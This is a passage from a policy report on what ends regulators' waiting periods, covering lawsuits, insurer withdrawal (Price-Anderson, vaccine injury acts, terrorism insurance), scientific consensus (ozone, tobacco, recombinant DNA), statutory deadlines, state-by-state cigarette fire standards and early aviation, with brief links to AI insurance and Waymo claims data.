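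A ruling on liability seems to prompt legislatures to act faster than the other three things "litigation" can mean, but they often act to protect the defendants. The main exception is the 2016 Backpage decision, after which Congress widened liability.

### Counting suits

Regulators might still want to watch the number of suits, which anyone can look up, but suits come late. Courts generally require an injury before they will hear a claim, and an increased risk is seldom enough. In the 2026 asbestos case, a firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, at twice the normal rate. The judges still called its claim of increased risk too vague. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the many claims filed in the 1990s mostly reflected exposure from before the mid-1970s. Even when the injury is immediate, a case can take years.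 A suit over a 2019 Tesla crash reached a verdict in 2025.

The number of lawsuits also depends on who is allowed to sue. For two decades, Section 230 kept most suits against online platforms from getting far. Contracts can also limit suits. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld terms that require customers to arbitrate complaints individually rather than join class actions. Two products could therefore hurt the same number of people but lead to very different numbers of suits, because only one company's customers had agreed to arbitration.

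The number of lawsuits can fall far short of the harm, as it did with tobacco. A 2012 court order required the companies to state publicly that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day, which is more people than had sued by 1992. The increase in suits after 1992 had more to do with lawyers' resources than with any change in the harm from cigarettes. Some of the lawyers had earned money and experience from asbestos cases, and sixty of them put $100,000 each into one national class action.

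Asbestos shows the opposite error, in which lawsuits overstate harm. People with noncancerous conditions filed 90 percent of new claims, and Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that most of them could carry on their daily activities as before. Lawyers settled most cases for a flat fee and grouped many of those that went to trial with as many as 100 others, which made weak claims cheap to bring and could encourage false ones. In 2005, a federal judge in Texas examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, and concluded that lawyers, doctors and screening companies had manufactured most of the diagnoses for money. Many of the claimants had already filed claims for asbestosis, a different disease.

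Mesothelioma claims are a better measure, because asbestos causes most cases and the diagnosis is hard to fake. They nearly doubled between 1994 and 2002 but remained a small share of the total, so a regulator watching only the total would have missed the increase.

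## Insurer withdrawal as a signal

Life insurers were wary of asbestos long before workers sued over it. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in a US government bulletin that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned down asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. The federal government first limited exposure in 1971. A refusal to sell cover may be a good early warning because insurers lose money when they underestimate a danger. However, insurers also refuse for reasons that have little to do with danger.

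Insurers withdraw by excluding a risk from a policy, capping their cover or leaving the market, and each step has its own usual cause.

A low coverage cap often means only that insurers have too little claims history. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that insurers prefer to enter a new market with small policies and wait for claims to come in before offering more. This is their own wait-and-see period, and a regulator can infer from it that the product is new.

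Exclusions are more informative when insurers fear losses that strike many policyholders at once. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million fire. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $200 million. Now suppose a single software fault has a 1 percent chance per year of destroying all 1,000 factories at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a $10 billion loss about once a century. An insurer with $1 billion in reserves can cover the fires but not the fault. Its refusal to cover the fault is therefore evidence about the size of the worst case rather than the average loss.

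Insurers may leave a market when they cannot estimate, even roughly, the chance or size of a loss. Their withdrawal can be a sign of danger, but sometimes what they cannot predict is how much courts will award.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors, and the companies wanted insurance against harming the public. They asked for $50 million to $100 million of cover when the whole world market would probably have provided $20 million or less for any one risk, according to Butler's 1959 paper for actuaries, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. Insurers responded by forming pools in spring 1956, more than a year before Congress acted. By 1959 the pools had 246 members and offered $60 million per reactor. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *Controlling the Atom*,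 a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). So insurers did offer cover, with an unusually high cap, although Trout writes of a "total lack" of it in the industry's early days.

The available insurance was still tiny compared with the losses people feared. In May 1956 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put the worst property damage from an accident at a modest reactor at $200 million. In June the commission raised the figure to $900 million for a larger reactor. By March 1957 its estimate for a big reactor had reached $7 billion, with up to 3,400 people killed. Some experts refused to guess how likely such an accident was, and others gave odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. At those odds, the fair yearly premium for a $7 billion loss is somewhere between $7 and $70,000, a range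 too wide for insurers to price the risk.

Utilities said they would not go ahead without more insurance. Consolidated Edison, which was planning a reactor near New York City, said it would build the plant but not load the fuel, and others said they would not start building. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act (*Public Law 85-256*), which required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident on top of it. The act capped everyone's total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst damage estimate. Mazuzan and Walker found that a congressional aide had suggested the $500 million as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars, rather than deriving it from an accident study.

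Chet Holifield, a member of the responsible committee, cited the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to offer full cover as evidence that reactors were not yet safe enough for cities. He wanted the government to build them on isolated sites. Congress instead removed the insurance obstacle to building.

The Act did contain some safety measures. It made an existing committee of reactor experts a statutory body, required it to publish a report on each power reactor application, and made hearings compulsory. Insurers had told the commission in 1955 that such a committee, and strict standards before licensing, were "absolutely necessary". The more immediate reason for the measures was probably a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. The commission had approved it in 1956 despite the committee's doubts, and had kept the committee's report from the public. The Act set no safety standards,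 and the commission had been able to license reactors since 1954, so insurers did not end a regulatory wait in this case.

Premiums turned out to be more informative than insurers' refusal. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, compared with the official estimate of one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means an accident every four years rather than every two centuries. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth, although premiums also include a margin for uncertainty and so probably overstate the risk.

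Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act, most recently until the end of 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor owners now provide most of the coverage that public money once did. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident every operator would owe up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the two sources together came to about $15.5 billion in early 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) calculated. At Three Mile Island in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

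### Vaccines and terrorism

In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population against a strain of swine flu that had killed a soldier in New Jersey. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, who would not supply it without insurance. In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant for injury claims. The epidemic never came, and the government paid roughly $90 million in claims, many of them for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

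A similar problem arose with childhood vaccines. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, saying it had caused brain damage. Two of the three companies selling it nationally stopped in 1984, and one of them, Connaught, blamed trouble getting liability insurance. The vaccine ran short, and officials advised doctors to postpone boosters. By 1986 the remaining company, Lederle, was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

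The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of November 1986 created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that pays injured children without requiring proof of fault. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Act limits what they can sue for. It also requires doctors to report certain reactions and tells the health secretary to promote safer vaccines. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects reached American infants in 1996, but Japan had used one since 1981, so it is unclear how much the Act contributed.

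The insurers had reason to fear the lawsuits, but the lawsuits were weak evidence of the vaccine's danger. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose families or doctors had blamed their brain damage on whooping cough vaccination. Eleven had mutations in a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy.

Terrorism insurance failed in a different way. Trout notes that before September 11, 2001, standard American business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss ever. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism or charge more to cover it, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed exclusions.

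Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 in response to the shortage of terrorism insurance after the September 11 attacks. The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and committed the government to paying most of the insured losses above a threshold. It did not require building owners to improve security. Congress had responded to the attacks themselves with a security law in November 2001, which put airport screening under a federal agency.

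| Risk | What insurers did | Statute | Money and liability | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Capped cover at $60 million | 1957 | Up to $500 million of public money, total liability capped | Public expert review of each application |
| Swine flu vaccine | Refused cover | 1976 | Government took over the claims | Written consent forms |
| Childhood vaccines | Became hard for makers to buy from | 1986 | No-fault fund, limits on suits | Reporting of reactions |
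| Terrorism | Excluded it or raised prices sharply | 2002 | Government shares insured losses | None |

In all four cases the lack of insurance threatened something the government wanted, such as power plants, vaccines or new buildings, so officials treated the missing insurance as the problem to solve. A regulator that uses insurer withdrawal as a trigger for safety rules should expect the industry to ask for public money and a liability cap instead.

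### Exclusions that changed little

Lawmakers have less reason to respond when an activity can carry on without the insurance. In 2006, three years after the SARS epidemic, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published a clause excluding losses caused by viruses from commercial property policies. State regulators approved it, and it drew little attention until Covid closed businesses in 2020. Trout says insurers completely failed to foresee the pandemic's business losses. That fits the many insurers elsewhere whose policies were unclear, but the American clause suggests that part of the industry foresaw the problem 14 years earlier.

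Cyber insurance has had low limits or broad exclusions for decades. Most policies still exclude the worst catastrophes, although customers want that cover. In 2022 the US Treasury asked for comments on a federal backstop, a preliminary step that falls far short of a statute.

Among the four case studies, the drone case comes closest to an insurer withdrawal. In June 2015 ISO issued standard clauses that let insurers exclude drones from general business policies. The FAA's registration rule for hobby drones followed six months later, but there is little reason to connect the two. Business policies already excluded aircraft, and the new clauses mainly settled whether a drone counted as one. Another of the clauses gave limited cover for drones named in the policy, and specialist aviation insurers sold separate cover. The FAA's rule applied to hobbyists, most of whom could still rely on their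 home insurance, which usually covered model aircraft.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers may do more for safety by staying in a market than by leaving it. Insurance can make policyholders careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh that carelessness. The outcome depends on how careless companies would be without insurance and how much insurers do to reduce carelessness.

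Companies tend to take too little care over rare disasters that hurt outsiders. A company worth $1 billion has little more financial reason to guard against a $10 billion loss than a $1 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. Its founder may also be overconfident or expect a government rescue. Customers can stop buying from a maker of dangerous power tools, but people who live near a reactor have no such leverage over its operator. Insurers therefore have the most room to improve safety where disasters like these are possible.

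Insurers use that room when they cover a few large companies, specialize in one industry and face no rivals who could copy their safety work. It also helps if the policyholders own the insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now covers American reactors, specializes in this way and has no rival for the compulsory cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly. An earlier paper, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), adds that a pool like this can lobby for stricter rules, because no competitor benefits at its expense.

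Insurers do worst where it is cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential, and some insurers teach employers how to avoid being sued. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, because by the time the claims arrive it is too late for higher premiums to change the behavior that caused them.

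The evidence for the framework is uneven, since studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks suggest that insurance reduced harm, while studies of small, frequent pollution found a weak benefit or an increase in harm. Trout does not try to measure the overall effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. Trout proposes that the leading AI developers should be required to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and that cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent company should not count. Trout would prefer the developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary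 policies.

### Insurers' data on Waymo

Insurer withdrawal did not end the wait-and-see period in any of the four case studies. Life insurers worried about genetic testing because they wanted the results, and Meta's insurers disputed old policies only after the youth-harm suits had begun. For automated driving, insurers' data tended to be reassuring.

In December 2024, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a study with Waymo. They compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with a benchmark for human drivers that Swiss Re built from about 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

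| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% fewer |

Waymo supplied the mileage and claims data and its employees co-wrote the study, so this was not an independent audit. There were only two injury claims, both still open, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even a true rate high enough to produce seven injury claims over that distance would be about a quarter of the human figure. Waymo's cameras may account for some of the gap by discouraging doubtful claims that an ordinary driver would have to settle.

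This study is more useful to a regulator than the federal crash reports because it measures claims per mile. It is weak on rare, severe events. American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, so 25 million miles of average human driving would usually involve no deaths. Low claim rates also don't rule out particular faults, such as the construction-zone fault behind Waymo's 2026 recall.

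## Scientific consensus as a signal

Scientists can sometimes predict a harm from its mechanism before it happens, which insurers do poorly because they rely mainly on past claims. A regulator could therefore treat agreement among scientists as a warning before anyone is hurt. But some of the best-known rules came before scientists agreed. With cigarettes, scientists agreed first, and Congress responded with a mild warning label.

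A scientific consensus requires agreement among nearly all the relevant experts, working with different methods and for different employers. A single striking study is not enough. In 1974 a paper in *Nature* argued that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and its authors later won a Nobel Prize. In 1998 a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but large studies later found none. A regulator without scientific training could not have told the good paper from the bad one by reading them, but could have asked whether other teams had found the same thing in other data.

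An official expert report carries more weight, and a non-scientist can check how the panel worked. For the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), scientists from 25 countries wrote or reviewed the text, and 43 of them met in Switzerland to go through the draft. A report by a few people picked by one ministry is much weaker evidence of what the field thinks.

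A measurement can reveal a harm without showing its cause, and it can also be wrong. In 1985, British scientists reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, and a separate report based on satellite data put the worldwide decline at about 1 percent a year. The Antarctic loss was real, but in 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review by more than 100 scientists, found that the satellite trend was much too large because researchers had misjudged how fast part of the instrument was wearing out.

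A regulator could identify scientific consensus using the procedure Hansen and Tickner applied to old controversies in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies and academies, and turned to journals only if they found neither. If the reviews conflicted, they usually treated the question as open, though they tolerated a few dissenters. The procedure suits old questions better than new technologies, which international bodies have seldom reviewed.

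### Ozone, 1974 to 1990

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In a 1974 paper, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules, and ozone blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. When the paper was published, nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

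DuPont, the largest CFC producer, asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for better research (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It also pledged to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment, which the academy broadly did the next year. Congress then set a low bar for regulation in a 1977 law, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health.

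In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nonessential spray cans, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts. By the strict test, this ended the American wait, ten years before the scientific review that tied CFCs to an observed loss of ozone. *The Option Space* says that industry held off regulation for a decade, but that is true only of other uses of CFCs. The spray-can ban was an easy first step because customers were already turning away from the product and one large manufacturer, Johnson Wax, had dropped CFCs in 1975.

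The case for wider controls then weakened. The EPA had proposed them in 1980, after an academy report predicted that 16 percent of the ozone would eventually disappear, but new academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. But springtime ozone over Antarctica had been falling ever faster since about 1979, and this went unnoticed while the estimates were being lowered.

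In March 1985 more than 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes, contained no controls. Two months later the British team published its finding that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect, but ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion.

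Formal negotiations on CFC controls began in December 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the evidence available at the time in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions, and models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Governments still signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000.

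Scientists began to agree on the cause soon afterward. Two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the deepest ozone hole yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel concluded that the evidence "strongly indicates" man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and wrote that these losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and similar gases. Benedick's statement that the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute" therefore fits only Antarctica.

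So the treaty came before the consensus, but the United Nations Environment Programme was already there to host the talks, and some of the industry had accepted international limits. An alliance of about 500 American companies did so in September 1986, and DuPont followed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont acted mostly out of self-interest. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, the company feared stricter rules at home, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. DuPont's chemists had identified candidate substitutes by the late 1970s, but no customer would pay for them while CFCs were on sale, so it took regulation to create the market. The Option Space therefore overstates how ready the substitutes were when it says DuPont had already developed profitable ones.

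Pielke (2012) also disputes the usual story, in which certain science led to public demand, then a treaty and finally substitutes. In the Dialogue Earth version of the essay, Pielke argues that substitutes made political action easier, so the case for it rested less on scientific certainty. The science still mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, because a "hole" frightened people in a way that a declining trend never had. Benedick considers an accepted body of common data the prerequisite for a deal, and about 150 scientists from several countries had produced one, in three volumes, in 1985. Negotiators could therefore agree on what was known and unknown without agreeing that CFCs had yet done any harm.

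The consensus mattered most for how strict the controls became. EPA officials had said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine buildup, so the treaty's 50 percent cut was too small even by the estimates of the time. But the treaty required regular expert reviews, and in June 1990 governments meeting in London used the new findings to agree on a complete phase-out by 2000.

### Cigarettes and recombinant DNA

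In 1950, two large studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The Surgeon General later appointed ten experts to review the evidence, after letting the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates. Their 1964 report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Because the industry had helped choose the panel, the companies could hardly call the report biased, which made it unusually good evidence of consensus.

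Congress passed its labeling law 18 months after the report, so by the strict test the consensus ended a wait. The Federal Trade Commission had wanted packs to say that smoking may cause death from cancer, but Congress settled for "may be hazardous to your health", which presented the panel's finding as only a possibility. Bommasani and colleagues recount that South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones.

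Biologists working with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, asked for restrictions before there was evidence of harm. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. They feared that bacteria able to live in the human gut might pick up genes from tumor viruses. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was but recommended that it resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and banned some experiments.

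The guidelines bound only researchers the agency funded, and private companies could ignore them. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977. Agreement came quickly partly because one agency paid for most of the research and hardly anyone had a product to sell. The fears proved exaggerated, and the agency began relaxing the rules in 1979, which it could do without a new law.

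| | Early warning | Experts agree about the harm | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1964 | 1965, pack labels |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1988, for Antarctica | 1978, American spray cans |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | From about 1979, that the risk was low | 1976, for recipients of federal grants |

### The usual lag

Spray cans went from warning to rule in four years, which is fast. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 case studies of when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. It dates the first warning about radiation to 1896 and about asbestos to 1898. Britain adopted its first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, and American federal limits came 40 years later. The agency's explanation is that the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on identifiable people,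 while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and usually come later, often to other people.

The agency picked hazards that turned out to be real, so these lags are not typical of all warnings. Many of the writers had also taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the ozone chapter, had led the discovery of the ozone hole. Still, the lags are longer than scientific uncertainty can explain. In a second volume, the European Environment Agency (2013) found that for hazards such as leaded petrol, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

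### Should regulators wait for consensus?

Companies and agencies often argue that regulation should wait until experts agree. DuPont did so in the 1970s, and in 2020 NHTSA cited a lack of consensus as its reason for not requiring safety assessments of automated cars. This argument depends on several assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

Waiting for scientific consensus assumes that agreement will come before serious harm. That was impossible with cigarettes, because the studies that persuaded doctors counted deaths. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, some for more than a century, so they keep damaging the ozone layer long after production stops. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice AI policymakers face between acting on thin evidence and acting too late.

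Regulators must also be able to tell when scientists agree. DuPont's pledge eventually worked, but it let the company alone decide what counted as "credible research," and the two or three years DuPont had asked for became thirteen. In early March 1988, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

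A more serious problem is that the regulated industry often holds the evidence or shapes it. Tobacco companies privately confirmed the dangers of smoking while paying for research meant to make the question look unsettled. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Bommasani and colleagues describe how oil companies publicly stressed uncertainty about global warming while their own scientists forecast it well. A company that can delay consensus can therefore delay any rule that has to wait for it. Industry money does not always delay consensus. In 1985 the British government, which opposed CFC controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and an American chemical industry association paid instead because its members wanted the question settled.

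Early warnings are sometimes wrong, which is an argument for waiting. Hansen and Tickner tested this argument by collecting 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. About a third involved real risks and another third were unresolved. Only four were clear false alarms that had led to government action, including American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin and the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

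Their figures do not show that 95 percent of warnings are right. They left out alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the scare over the vaccine and autism, even though it reduced vaccination in Britain. They also counted a case as false only if there was high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Such confidence is rare, so some of the unresolved cases are probably false alarms too. The study is better evidence that critics' lists of overregulation are unreliable than that precautionary measures are seldom mistaken.

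Experts can also agree and be wrong, as when they expected a swine flu epidemic in 1976. Most members of the government's vaccine advisory committee favored a vaccination program, reasoning that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. One member proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, the head of the federal disease-control agency and a few others rejected this during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people fell ill. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated.

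## Deadlines, other governments and industry requests

The FAA issued the rule that let American businesses fly drones after Congress gave it a deadline, not after an accident, a verdict, an insurer's refusal or an agreement among scientists. Other wait-and-see periods ended because another government acted first or the industry asked for rules.

### Do agencies meet deadlines?

Without a deadline, American law requires agencies only to act within a "reasonable time", which courts interpret generously. Yackee and Yackee (2016) matched federal statutes with the rules that followed over forty years and found that many of the powers Congress grants never lead to a binding rule.

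Congress can instead write a date into the law, but agencies miss about half of these dates. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015) collected about 4,300 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and could check roughly 2,700. Agencies met 46 to 51 percent of those, depending on which ones are counted. The true figure may be a little lower, because Atherley relied on due dates that agencies reported themselves and gave them the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague. The EPA missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, according to Yidi Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025).

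An agency that misses a deadline may still finish sooner because of it. In the standard study, *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, but a deadline sped up a rule by about 100 days. Suppose Congress allows one year for a rule that would otherwise take 28 months. If the agency takes 25 months, it is 13 months late but three months faster than it would have been. Lateness therefore partly reflects how optimistic Congress was about the time needed. Atherley notes that agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days just to finalize a rule they have already proposed.

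The estimate of 100 days could be too low or too high. Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important rules, which usually take longer, so the true effect may be larger. But *A Race for the Regs* shows that Congress sets more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. An agency whose leaders already want the rule might have hurried without a deadline, so the true effect may be smaller.

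Acting faster somewhat reduces the quality of regulators' work. Atherley cites studies that link deadlines to weaker economic analysis and to mistakes in implementing rules. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline more often issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. These are measures of procedure, and a hurried rule can still prevent harm. Evidence on outcomes comes from drug approvals, where the FDA works to a deadline for each product. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later, but the FDA disputed their data.

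### What makes a deadline bite

Agencies meet nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set, by Atherley's count. They probably meet these more often than deadlines set by Congress partly because a judge hears from the agency about what is feasible before choosing a date. But agencies also risk contempt of court if they ignore a judge, while ignoring Congress may bring only a letter of complaint.

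A court sets such a date only if somebody sues and the law clearly requires a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes two suits that failed. In one, conservationists wanted protection for river herring, but the statute said the government "may" write a plan, so the court could not compel one. The other followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, after which a presidential commission recommended changes to the environmental review of offshore drilling. The Interior Department began considering them in 2011 and then stopped. More than six years later, a court held that it could not force the department to decide.

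Even a clear duty can take years to enforce. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in oil tanks. In 2000 a federal appeals court had to order the Coast Guard to write them. Courts can order an agency to issue a rule but cannot dictate what the rule says, so a reluctant agency can comply by issuing a weak one.

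Congress can avoid the need for a lawsuit by writing a default rule, which lawyers call a hammer, that takes effect if the agency does nothing. A 1984 law on hazardous waste contained at least 44 deadlines for the EPA, according to Mastrodimos (2023), and hammers backed some of them. For example, the law banned the disposal of certain wastes on land unless the EPA decided within 32 months that a ban was unnecessary. Waste companies had previously gained from delay, but the threat of a ban gave them a reason to want the agency to finish.

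A 1990 food labeling law set a milder consequence for missing a deadline. If the FDA did not finish its rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding. Congress could write that default without knowing anything about nutrition labels. But it works only if the agency has published a proposal, and proposals can also be late. The FAA published its proposal for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight almost eleven months late.

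The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective. It also cites a case study in which the agency met its deadline by neglecting other duties, passing decisions to junior staff and leaving too little time for some scientific questions.

Wu proposes rewarding punctual agencies instead, by having courts review their rules less strictly. Gersen and O'Connell thought that some courts already did this, but Wu searched federal appeals cases that mentioned deadlines and found only two out of 103 that supported the idea. An agency freed from strict judicial review may write worse rules. The reward would also not help an agency that lacks the power to make the rule.

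### When another government moves first

A rule in one place can change what companies want elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer would spend $2 million a year on a separate version of its product for each state with a strict rule, or $20 million a year to make every unit to the strict standard. If only one state has the rule, the company makes two versions and fights the rule elsewhere. Once eleven states have it, separate versions would cost $22 million a year, so it is cheaper to convert everything. The company then loses nothing if the remaining states adopt the rule, and it gains if the rule applies to a competitor that has not converted.

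Fire standards for American cigarettes followed roughly this path. For decades, cigarettes dropped on beds and sofas were the leading cause of deaths in house fires. Manufacturers could reduce the danger by adding bands of thicker paper, which make an unattended cigarette go out. The industry blocked federal action, but *Compromise or Capitulation*, an analysis of tobacco law, points out that no federal law stopped the states from setting fire standards. New York's standard took effect in 2004 and allowed no more than a quarter of the cigarettes in a laboratory test to burn to the end.

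At first the companies made one version for New York and another for the other states. Gregory Connolly and colleagues reported in 2005 that about 10 percent of the cigarettes they tested from New York burned to the end, compared with nearly all of those from California and Massachusetts. They also found no effect on New York's cigarette sales. This gave legislators elsewhere evidence that the rule worked and that the feared costs had not appeared. Other states copied New York's test, and in 2007 the manufacturer R.J. Reynolds said it would convert all its brands. By 2011 every state had passed such a law, but there was still no federal law.

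Because the states copied one another, their separate laws worked much like a national standard. When states write different rules, companies have a stronger reason to ask for a single national law that preempts (overrides) them. That law may be weaker than the strictest state's. The 2009 tobacco law preempted most state standards for tobacco products, but not the fire rules. *Compromise or Capitulation* describes preemption as a key industry strategy against strong tobacco controls.

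One government's rules have less influence elsewhere when companies can easily vary what they do by location. A cigarette factory saves money by making one product for every market, but a robotaxi company can operate in Arizona without meeting the conditions of California's permits. Online platforms can likewise apply a country's age limit only to accounts in that country.

### Why aviation asked for rules

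After the First World War, American pilots bought surplus army planes cheaply and toured the country selling rides. Federal law did not require pilot licenses or plane inspections. *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a history of American aviation policy, describes a public that loved flying as a spectacle but did not trust it as transport. In 1921 more than fifty executives and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, wrote that aviation was the only industry that wanted federal regulation. *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* (Lee, 1984) calls this hyperbole, which Hoover probably meant to liven up a congressman's speech.

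The executives mainly wanted public trust. Manufacturers hoped that official certificates would weed out unsafe designs and reassure buyers. Airlines also had no liability insurance, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The industry worried about conflicting state laws too, although few states had acted. Massachusetts licensed pilots, and The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* (1922) quoted a supporter who wanted nationwide safety rules.

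The industry's requests were not enough to get a law passed. Several bills failed over the next few years because of indifference, quarrels within the industry and fears for states' rights. Two developments in 1925 changed the politics. In February, Congress turned airmail routes over to private companies that nobody supervised. In September, the navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminally neglecting aviation. Mitchell's allies wanted a single department for all military and civil flying. President Coolidge did not, and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended a small bureau in the Commerce Department instead.

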